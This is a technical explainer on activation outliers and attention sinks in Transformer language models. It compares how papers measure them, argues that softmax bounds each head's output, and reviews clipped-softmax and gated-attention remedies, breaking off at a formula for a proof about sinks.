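# Activation outliers in Transformers: softmax attention compared with linear attention

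## Activation outliers and how they are measured

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes for each input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. Activation outliers are activations far larger than those around them. They occur in nearly all large language models built as Transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, a typical activation partway through the computation has a size of about 0.2, while the largest exceeds 2,600.

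Activation outliers make it hard to save compute by running models in low-precision arithmetic, and researchers disagree about what causes them. One explanation is softmax, the exponential formula that a standard Transformer uses to set how much each word draws on the words before it. If that is right, models with linear attention, which don't use softmax, should have less extreme activations. Papers on the question report the number and size of outliers, but they often define outliers differently, so this section starts with the definitions.

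### The parts of a Transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ = 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. Each position in the list is a channel. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA2-7B), and no layer replaces it. Each one computes an output and adds it to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write a single step as

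$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $F$ is an attention layer or a feed-forward layer; the two alternate. Because the stream is a sum, a huge number that one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

RMSNorm divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it (real models also multiply each channel by a learned weight). If all $d = 4{,}096$ channels hold 0.2, each comes out as 1. If one channel instead holds 2,600, it comes out at about 64, close to the maximum of $\sqrt{d}$, and the others shrink to about 0.005. One large value therefore shrinks the rest of the token's vector for every layer that reads it.

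Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer has many heads working side by side, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each head multiplies each token's normalized vector by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score of token $i$ for an earlier token $j$ is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax then turns the scores into weights,

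$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}},$$

which are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

The feed-forward layer works on each token alone. In most current models it multiplies two projections of the token's vector together, channel by channel, and sends the product through a final matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$. The largest values usually first appear there.

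### Three things that go by the name of outlier

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the most extreme values massive activations. Each massive activation, or spike, is a single value at one token and one channel. In LLaMA2-7B, the paper reports at most four among the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state, which is the residual stream of a short text at one layer. They always appeared in channels 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or newline. The four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the hundredth largest was 10.6. The values barely depended on the input. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The tokens that carry massive activations vary by model. In LLaMA2-13B only the starting token does, while in Mixtral-8x7B words such as "and" and "of" do too.

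An outlier channel is large relative to other channels at nearly every token, but not necessarily in absolute terms. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) calls such a channel a residual sink. In the paper's measurements of Qwen3-Next, no activation exceeded 38.5, yet channel 1572 was consistently the largest across tokens.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks appear in the attention weights $A_{ij}$, not in the residual stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, excludes tokens that receive much attention because they are informative. Roughly speaking, heads put weight on sinks because the weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful.

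Qiu and colleagues' account of Qwen3-235B-A22B has all three in one model:

| Token | Channel 1806 | Channel 1423 | Attention received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | over 1,000 (massive activation) | over 1,000 (massive activation, in an outlier channel) | high from nearly all tokens (attention sink) |
| Most later tokens | ordinary | consistently large (outlier channel) | ordinary |

Channel 1423 at the first token is an outlier of both kinds, but the two kinds do not overlap in every model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

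Papers use inconsistent terms for these outliers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) separates massive activations from "channel-wise outliers", and *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) separates "massive" from "systematic" outliers. Both make the same distinction as above. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses "massive activations" for values found in every token's representation in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. These are outlier channels in the sense used here.

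### Peaks and thresholds

The simplest measure is the peak activation, the largest absolute value in the residual stream. It needs no threshold, but it does not distinguish a spike from an outlier channel. Because it is a maximum, it can rise but never fall as researchers feed in more text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state, a definition they describe as loose. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition but takes the median over the channels of the single token that holds the value. This lowers the ratio when a spike token's other channels are larger than usual. Qwen2.5-1.5B reaches 7,968, but the median within the token holding that value is 13.9, so the ratio is about 570 and the model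 does not meet the definition.

*SignRot* (2026) tests whether a token's largest channel outweighs all its other channels combined, without using the median. It uses this test because a common compression method breaks down under that condition. By this test, most models with up to 13 billion weights have two to six affected layers, with at most about three affected tokens per text in each.

Rules for identifying outlier channels vary much more. Dettmers and colleagues introduced the best-known rule in 2022, which counts a channel as an outlier if its activations exceed 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues used this rule to find their 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same cutoffs to a set of 6-billion-weight models and found no outlier channels in any of them. A fixed cutoff of 6.0 is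 of little use for comparing models whose activations differ in overall scale.

The six-standard-deviation rule adapts to that scale. *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) defines a channel as an outlier if its largest absolute activation lies more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean. Using a six-sigma threshold, *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) found 4,230 outliers among the 131,072 layer-and-channel pairs in LLaMA-2-7B, or 3.2%. That is about 130 channels per layer, whereas the 2022 rule yields 10 in total for the same model.

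The *Mamba-PTQ* rule uses a channel's maximum, so a single spike at one token can flag the whole channel, and the resulting count mixes the two kinds of outlier. Rules based on averages mostly avoid this. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) requires a channel's mean absolute value to exceed six times the mean over all channels. Raman and colleagues require the channel's mean to lie $m$ standard deviations above the tensor's average, with $m$ set to 4, and the channel's own spread to be small. They also show results for $m$ set to 2 and 6, and the number of outlier channels changes with $m$.

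### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are without any cutoff. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of about 3. However, $x$ can range over different quantities. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes the kurtosis across the channels of one token at one layer. If one channel is much larger than the rest, the result is close to the number of channels $d$, which can be in the thousands. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) first computes each channel's root-mean-square size over many inputs and then takes the kurtosis of those sizes. This measure ranges from 1, when all channels have equal size, to $d$.

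*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports per-channel kurtosis under 10 for linear attention models and Mamba, a related recurrent design, and over 30 for the softmax model Qwen2.5. This measure can miss outlier channels because it subtracts each channel's own mean. A channel that stays near 50 at every token has no heavy tail, so its kurtosis may be no higher than an ordinary channel's. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* found that the outlier channels it examined had shifted means but no unusual spread. Low per-channel kurtosis is therefore evidence against spikes but provides very little information about outlier channels, so the comparison supports blaming softmax less strongly than it seems to.

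Even with a fixed method, the result depends on where in the network activations are measured. In a fine-tuned 12-layer model, *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) measured a kurtosis of 9 at the embeddings and 271 at layer 11.

### Counting sinks

Attention sinks are usually measured by the share of heads that have one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) averages the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and all later tokens, and counts a head as having a sink at $k$ if the average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. According to the paper, there is no principled way to choose $\epsilon$. The paper fixes the text length, for example at 64 tokens, because the score changes with length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 64 tokens, and count sinks at any token in the first half of the text.

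The survey of attention sinks describes another rule, under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average token's by a large factor, such as 1,000. The two rules give different results on short texts. Each row of softmax weights sums to 1, so the average token receives a total of exactly 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. In a 64-token text, no token can receive 1,000 times the average, so the count is zero even if every head attends only to the first token.

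Attention sinks and activation outliers need to be measured separately, because a model can have many sinks but small activations, or an outlier channel but hardly any sinks, as in Qwen3-Next. If one paper reports that an architecture "reduces outliers" and another reports that outliers persist, both may be right, because they may use different measures.

### How large the peaks are in open models

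The widest survey of peak activations in recent open models is by Chen and colleagues, from May 2026. They ran 27 released models on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens in total, and included 24 of the models, from eight families, in the main analysis. The texts cover mathematics, code, web pages, reference works, Chinese and other languages. The researchers recorded activations at six kinds of location, including the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. To check that the maxima did not depend on a few unusual texts, they repeated the scan on random subsets for four models, and the peaks varied by at most about 10%.

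| Model | Peak activation | Median in the same token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 180 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

The peaks range from 122 to 696,320, nearly four orders of magnitude, and model size alone does not explain the differences. Larger models within a family usually have higher peaks, but Gemma-3-27B-it and Qwen3-32B are similar in size and their peaks differ twentyfold. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar total size, though this comparison covers only two pairs of models. In one training run of Ling-mini, the peak rose steadily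 from 7,648 to 10,240 over four checkpoints. In 22 of the 24 models, the maximum was in the residual stream.

Chen and colleagues report that 20 of the 24 models pass their per-token version of the 2024 rule. But for two of those 20, the values shown in their table give ratios below 1,000 (about 740 for Qwen3.5-27B and about 60 for Gemma-2-2B). If these two models do pass, they must do so at some other token or layer.

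Published results conflict more sharply on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family. Qiu and colleagues write that massive activations disappear in it, which they attribute to a learned sink built into its attention. Chen and colleagues measured an activation of 43,008 in GPT-OSS-20B, with a median of 5.94 in the same token, which easily meets the rule. Qiu and colleagues used activations averaged over all layers, while Chen and colleagues searched every layer for its maximum. Averaging should shrink a spike confined to a few layers, but Chen and colleagues place GPT-OSS among the models whose peaks rise early and stay high, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy.

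The survey does not isolate the effect of softmax, because its matched comparisons vary model size, expert routing, image input, instruction tuning and training stage, but not the attention mechanism. It also covers texts of at most 4,096 tokens, so it leaves open whether peaks grow in longer ones.

### Why the large values matter

Engineers make models cheaper to run by quantization, which stores numbers as small integers. In the simplest scheme a whole tensor (an array of activations) shares one scale. With $b$ bits, as Czakó and colleagues write it, the step between neighbouring representable values is

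$$\Delta = \frac{\max |X|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

For 8 bits, the divisor is 127. If the largest value in the tensor is 1,000, the step is about 7.9, and everything smaller than half a step, about 3.9, rounds to zero. The LLaMA2-7B hidden state above has a maximum of 2,622, so its step is 20.6 and its cutoff is 10.3. Its hundredth largest value is 10.6, so all but about a hundred of its values would round to zero.

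*Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip that uses 8-bit quantization with one scale per tensor. When its designers ran the small translation model T5-small on it directly, the output was incoherent from the start. At one middle layer, the largest channel reached about 9,531, while the median channel's maximum was 72, which is less than one quantization step.

Chen and colleagues tested eight models for the same effect by measuring signal strength relative to rounding error at the layer with the highest peak. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had a peak of 122, scored 29 decibels, while most models with medium or high peaks scored 10 to 14. Peak size does not fully explain the scores, because two other Qwen3.5 models with fairly low peaks also scored far below the 0.8B model.

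Removing activation outliers can severely damage a model's performance. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, became infinite. When they set the same activations to their average values, accuracy and perplexity barely changed. The model evidently needs large values in those places, but the values don't need to carry information about the text.

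In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing the spikes just after $W_{\text{down}}$ in the feed-forward layer raised perplexity from 5.6 to above a million. Raman and colleagues zeroed them just before that matrix instead, and perplexity rose only to 6.2. They conclude that most spikes are dispensable. Their measurements suggest a weaker conclusion, because the earlier intervention shrank the spike without erasing it. The two affected channels fell from 328 and −303 to 24 and −22, about a fourteenth of their size, and kept almost the same ratio to each other. RMSNorm discards overall size and keeps proportions, so a smaller spike may still have much of the same effect.

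Methods that reshape the activations before rounding have to treat the two kinds of outlier differently. One popular method rotates the vector so that each outlier spreads over all channels. Czakó and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B this lowered the rounding error in most places but raised it at the two feed-forward layers with massive activations. Rotation turns a spike of size $o$ into values of about $o/\sqrt{d}$ in all $d$ channels, which are still large when $o$ is in the thousands.

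## What softmax does to an extreme attention score

A softmax head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output can't be larger than the largest of them, however extreme the attention scores become. The simplest argument for blaming softmax is that attention scores can become extreme and the exponential magnifies the differences between them, so an extreme score should make the layer's output spike. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because averaging limits the size of the output.

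### How large scores get

The standard design doesn't cap attention scores. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, describes a 53-billion-weight test run in which the largest score quickly passed 1,000. According to the report, scores that high usually bring sudden jumps in the training loss, and occasionally training diverges. Only a few heads produced such scores. When training K2 itself, the team shrank a head's query and key weights whenever its largest score went above 100.

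In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate. *MERIT* (2025) reports that these models fail when their largest score reaches about 10,000. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a training run of a model like GPT-2 by rounding the gradients of the query and key weights to four bits. Scores reached 1.73 million, the highest of these figures.

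### What the exponential does to a lead

All of these figures are maximum scores, but softmax responds only to differences between scores. For a given query, let $s_j$ be token $j$'s score and $A_j$ its weight. All the weights share one denominator, which cancels in the ratio of any two:

$$\frac{A_j}{A_k} = e^{s_j - s_k}.$$

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so if all ten tokens score 1,000, each gets 10% of the weight. A token that scores $D$ higher than another gets $e^D$ times as much weight, which is about 150 times for a difference of 5 and about 22,000 times for a difference of 10.

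Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens, and one token's score is $D$ higher than the scores of the other 999, which are tied. Softmax gives that token a weight of $e^D/(e^D + 999)$. For the weight to reach 99%, $e^D$ must equal $99 \times 999 = 98{,}901$, so $D = \ln(98{,}901) \approx 11.5$.

| Lead over 999 tied rivals | Weight on the leading token | Weight on all the others together |
|---|---|---|
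| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% |
| 7 | 52% | 48% |
| 11.5 | 99% | 1% |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 100%, to any practical precision | 0% |

*Sessa* (2026) proves that, even if the other tokens' scores aren't tied, the top token among $n$ gets a weight of at least $1-\delta$ whenever its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\ln((n-1)/\delta)$. For 1,000 tokens and a weight of 99%, that lead is again about 11.5. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so in the tied case it is 18.4 for a million tokens.

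As a score's lead grows from about 5 to about 12, the exponential raises its attention weight as dramatically as claimed. Beyond that, the weight barely changes because it is already close to 1 and can't exceed it, so a head with a lead of 1,000 gives practically the same output as one with a lead of 50.

### Why the output stays bounded

Since the head's output $o$ is the weighted average $\sum_j A_j v_j$ of the value vectors, the triangle inequality gives

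$$\lVert o \rVert \;\le\; \sum_j A_j \lVert v_j \rVert \;\le\; \Big(\max_j \lVert v_j \rVert\Big) \sum_j A_j \;=\; \max_j \lVert v_j \rVert .$$

The first inequality requires the weights to be non-negative, and the final equality requires them to sum to 1. Softmax guarantees both for any scores, so the bound doesn't depend on them. The same argument applies to each coordinate, so a head can't produce a spike in a coordinate where none of its value vectors has one.

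In *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) criticized softmax attention because its output can never leave the region that the value vectors enclose, which they argued makes the network less flexible and harder to train. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) gives an exact limit on the output's length for weights of any sign. If no value vector is longer than 1, the longest possible output equals the sum of the weights' absolute values. For softmax that sum is always 1, a guarantee that linear attention doesn't generally have. This matters because weights such as 3 and −2 also add up to 1 but can produce an output of length 5.

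Within the bound, a large lead can make a head's output longer or shorter. Suppose 1,000 value vectors of length 1 point in random directions. Equal weights average them to a vector of length about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. A large lead for any one of them gives an output of length about 1, which is some thirty times longer but still doesn't exceed the length of the value vectors.

Now suppose that the favoured token's value vector has length 0.01 and all the others have length 1. With 99% of the weight on the favoured token, the output has length at most

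$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.02.$$

If the lead grows to 20, this falls to 0.01, and the head outputs almost nothing. Trained models are much closer to this second case. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaMA2-7B the tokens with massive activations receive very high attention but have comparatively small value vectors, and that the pattern holds in most heads and layers. A near-zero output is useful when a head has no relevant information to add.

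A softmax head can output zero, or close to it. Equal weights on two opposite value vectors cancel exactly, and one token with a tiny value vector is enough for the case above. So when Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* that a softmax head "cannot cheaply output nothing", the claim is too strong in general. It is more convincing for the molecular graphs they study, because no atom is a natural place to put unwanted attention, while text always has a first token that can take it.

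### Two meanings of "quadratic"

When papers call softmax attention quadratic, they usually mean that its computation grows with roughly the square of the text's length, not that it squares its inputs. Each token needs a score for itself and for every earlier token, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 scores per head, and a text twice as long needs about four times as many. This growth in the number of scores doesn't make any single score larger. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, use "quadratic" in this sense when they list softmax's computational drawbacks. The developers of Motif 3, a large language model, ran into the problem when they wanted to monitor the largest score during training. *Motif 3* (2026) explains that recomputing the scores would have added a quadratic pass at every layer, so they used running maxima that their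 attention code already kept.

The other meaning could matter for magnitude. A score is a product of a query and a key, which the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ project from the hidden state. If attention read the residual stream directly, making the vectors of two tokens 1,000 times larger would make their score a million times larger. RMSNorm rules this out, because it gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt d$. It follows that

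$$|s_{ij}| \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\, \sigma(W_Q)\, \sigma(W_K),$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that a matrix $W$ can stretch a vector (the learned scales of RMSNorm count as part of the matrices). In LLaMA2-7B, where $d$ = 4,096 and $d_{\text{head}}$ = 128, the first factor is about 362. This ceiling is the same whether the residual stream holds a spike of 2,600 or of 2.6 million. A spike does change the direction of the normalized vector, and with it which queries and keys match.

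The score is quadratic in the weights, so if training doubles both $W_Q$ and $W_K$, every score quadruples. Wortsman and colleagues found that in their failing runs the queries and keys had grown larger without becoming better aligned, and they suspect the quadratic dependence caused the failures. According to *QUEST* (2026), a longer query makes that token's attention sharper, a longer key makes a token attract more attention in general, and both can keep growing until the scores explode.

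*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists the usual remedies: normalizing queries and keys, capping the scores, or limiting the weights. The scores can still grow after queries and keys are normalized. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the learned scales that follow the normalization can grow, so the largest score rose slowly before it levelled off.

Softmax turns the product of a query and a key into a weight between 0 and 1, however large the product is. A gated feed-forward layer also multiplies two projections of its input, but it doesn't normalize the product before applying the output matrix.

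### Where large values could still come from

The bound covers a single head before the output matrix $W_O$, which combines all the heads and writes the result to the residual stream. With $H$ heads, the whole layer satisfies

$$\lVert \text{output} \rVert \le \sigma(W_O)\, \sqrt{H}\, \max \lVert v \rVert \le \sigma(W_O)\, \sigma(W_V)\, \sqrt{H d}.$$

For LLaMA2-7B, with 32 heads, $\sqrt{Hd}$ is again about 362. One attention layer could therefore write a value of 2,600 only if the stretch factors of $W_O$ and $W_V$ multiplied to at least 7. This is possible, but many heads would have to write in the same direction. The cause would be large weights in $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the attention scores would only determine which value vectors contributed.

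Softmax attention can also produce sizeable outliers without any feed-forward layers, as contributions from many attention layers add up. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model in which they replaced every feed-forward layer with another attention layer. Its peak activation was 637, about a sixth of the 3,818 in the ordinary version. The large values built up gradually, and an average of about 10 per layer over 64 layers would be enough to reach that peak.

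Here the large hidden values build up through the sum over layers, and a softmax can limit them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested a small model that mixes softmax and linear attention layers. In one version, a softmax-weighted average of earlier layers' outputs replaced the usual running sum. The average largest hidden value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. The paper notes that part of the drop is arithmetic, because a weighted average of earlier outputs can't exceed the largest of them.

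Softmax itself doesn't magnify gradients during training. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is $A_j(1 - A_j)$, which is never more than 1/4. It is about 0.01 when the weight is 99%, and about two millionths when the score leads the others by 20. An and colleagues argue that softmax keeps sending gradients to all queries and keys because no weight is ever exactly zero. That is true, but those gradients are tiny once attention is this concentrated.

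A feedback loop between queries and keys is a more serious possibility. The gradient that reaches a query is the score gradient multiplied by the keys, and the gradient that reaches a key is the score gradient multiplied by the queries. Larger keys therefore bring larger updates to the query weights, and larger queries bring larger updates to the key weights. Xie and colleagues found this runaway growth even when they injected rounding errors outside the query and key weights. All four runs without normalized queries and keys collapsed, while none of the four matching runs with normalization did. In another test, they removed the part of every update that lay along the three strongest directions of the query and key matrices. The query matrix's stretch factor then stayed between 11 and 15, while in control runs it climbed to between 237 and 491. These results are good evidence that extreme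 scores are a symptom of a dangerous instability, but they don't connect the scores to spikes in the residual stream.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may matter more for outlier channels. *From Attention to Activation* trained GPT-2 models that all used softmax and measured the kurtosis of their hidden states. It was 140 with Adam, the usual choice, 70 with RMSProp, and about 3 with plain gradient descent. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp scale each weight's update separately. The model trained with plain gradient descent also learned the least, which confounds the comparison, but softmax alone evidently didn't produce the outliers.

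An and colleagues still call softmax attention the "root cause" of outliers, and their argument is compatible with the bound because it is indirect. A head needs a wide range of scores to put nearly all its weight on one token, but normalization compresses the inputs from which it computes those scores. They argue that earlier feed-forward layers compensate by writing very large values for the favoured tokens. The arithmetic makes this plausible. After RMSNorm, a typical channel of an ordinary token in LLaMA2-7B holds about 1, while a spike channel can hold up to 64, so a modest weight on that channel can supply a lead of 11.5. The arithmetic doesn't show that a model has to do it this way, since larger query and key weights would also raise the scores.

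## Why attention heads put their weight on one uninformative token

A head that has nothing useful to add to a token should output zero. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so the head can't set them all to zero, but it can make its output nearly zero by putting almost all its weight on a token with a tiny value vector. This is the do-nothing (or "no-op") explanation of attention sinks.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, cites two heads that put their weight on the first token on some inputs. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The other, in LLaMA2-7B, spreads its attention over many tokens on computer code but attends almost only to the first token on Wikipedia-style text.

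Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of $p_i$ when it processes token $i$. Let $v_s$ be the sink's value vector and $\bar{o}_i$ the softmax average over all the other tokens. The head's output is then

$$o_i = (1-p_i)\,\bar{o}_i + p_i\, v_s .$$

If $v_s$ is near zero, only the first term matters, and $p_i$ controls how much the head contributes. The head contributes at full strength when $p_i = 0$ and at 1% of that when $p_i = 0.99$. Since $p_i$ depends on the query, the same head can be active for one token and nearly inactive for the next.

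A head that concentrates its attention can only be silent if the sink's value vector is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if the sink gets a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon\, V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 99% of the weight on the sink and an output at most 1% as long as $V_{\max}$, the sink's value vector can be at most about 2% as long. The remaining tokens have too little weight to cancel anything bigger.

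### Evidence from BERT and vision models

Earlier researchers had suggested that attention heads in BERT attend to separator tokens when they have no useful update to make. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023), which investigated why BERT was so hard to quantize, connected this behaviour to activation outliers.

"Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing" reports the outliers found when BERT-base processed pairs of sentences, counting every feed-forward output in layers 10 and 11 (of 12) that lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. The outliers occurred in only a few channels, and over 97% of them coincided with separator markers, full stops or commas. They were therefore closer to massive activations than to outlier channels. The paper also describes a head that put almost all its weight on these same tokens.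 Their value vectors were small, so the product of weights and values was close to zero. In some examples the head put part of its weight on other tokens and made a partial update.

The researchers chose this head because channel 180, which had the most outliers, is in the third block of 64 channels, and BERT-base has 12 heads of 64 channels each. That is a weak reason, because the query, key and value matrices mix all the channels before the model divides them among the heads. But they found similar patterns in several other heads, so the result doesn't depend on this choice.

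A small vision model with 22 million weights gave similar results. Its outliers were mostly in uninformative image patches, such as background, and a head in the next layer gave those patches most of its attention. These patches had clearly smaller value vectors than the others, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or its training too short, for the pattern to develop fully.

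From these observations they proposed a four-step explanation for the outliers:

1. Some heads learn to put most of their weight on common, uninformative tokens with small value vectors.
2. Pushing the weights on all other tokens towards zero requires a wide range of scores. An exact zero would require an infinite range.
3. Normalization shrinks large inputs before attention reads them, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to write very large values to produce that range.
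4. Softmax never reaches exact zero, so training keeps sending gradients that enlarge the outliers.

The first two steps are well supported, although a lead of about 11.5 is enough in practice. An and colleagues make the same claims about normalization and gradients, and their argument has the same weaknesses. Larger query and key weights would also work, and the gradients are tiny once attention is concentrated.

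Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of attention sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision model from Meta. Many were do-nothing sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. Others, mostly in deeper layers, were what the researchers call broadcast sinks, which had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token. Setting the value vector to zero substantially changed the model's final representations for broadcast sinks but made little difference for do-nothing sinks. Blocking attention to a do-nothing sink, or giving it an ordinary token's value vector, did cause damage. These tests cover only vision models, but they show that a head that puts heavy attention on one token isn't necessarily doing nothing.

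### Two ways to let a head output zero

If heads create outliers because they can't output zero, an easier route to zero should make the outliers shrink. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)A_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0 .$$

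With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each gets about 0.8%, so all the weights become zero and the head outputs nothing. Unlike a sink, which concentrates attention on one token, this requires no large scores.

The results for different settings fit this arithmetic. At $\gamma = -0.03$, the largest value in BERT's attention outputs fell from 735 with standard softmax to 20. At $\gamma = -0.003$, it fell only to 688. The cutoff is then about 0.3%, and 128 weights that sum to 1 can't all be below 0.3%, so at least one token must still get more weight than that. Raising $\zeta$ above 1, which allows exact ones but not exact zeros, did not reduce the largest value (741). In a smaller BERT, setting $\gamma$ between $-2/T$ and $-4/T$ worked well for text lengths $T$ from 32 to 256.

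Gated attention keeps the softmax and multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small learned function computes from the token. A gate near zero brings the head's output close to zero, whatever its attention weights are. The simplest version adds less than 0.009% to the size of BERT-base.

| Model | Attention | Full-precision result | Largest value in attention output | Result in 8 bits |
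|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (perplexity) | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125m (perplexity) | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| ViT-S/16 (accuracy) | Standard | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
| | Clipped | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

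Lower perplexity is better. The fourth column covers only attention outputs, whereas BERT's strongest outliers appear in feed-forward outputs. The 8-bit results give some evidence about the rest of the network, because the researchers quantized activations throughout it, and BERT could hardly have recovered so well if large outliers had remained elsewhere.

Clipped softmax failed on OPT, a language model that reads from left to right. The largest value fell, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728 and the 8-bit model got worse. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. The reason may be that early tokens have few tokens to attend to. The third token, for example, has only three weights, at least one of which must be a third or more, so clipping can't bring them all to zero and the token would still need a sink.

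Gating also helped larger versions of OPT, but less completely. At 1.3 billion weights, the largest value fell from 428 to 67 and the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still well above the full-precision perplexity of 12.2. The experiments went no larger, though later work tested gates at much greater scale.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments leave open whether sinks are necessary or just a habit that training falls into. Ran-Milo proved that for one kind of task they are necessary. Each text begins with a fixed first token and has one trigger token at a random position $j$. All tokens except the first also carry random content. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first:

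$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k, \qquad y_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j .$$

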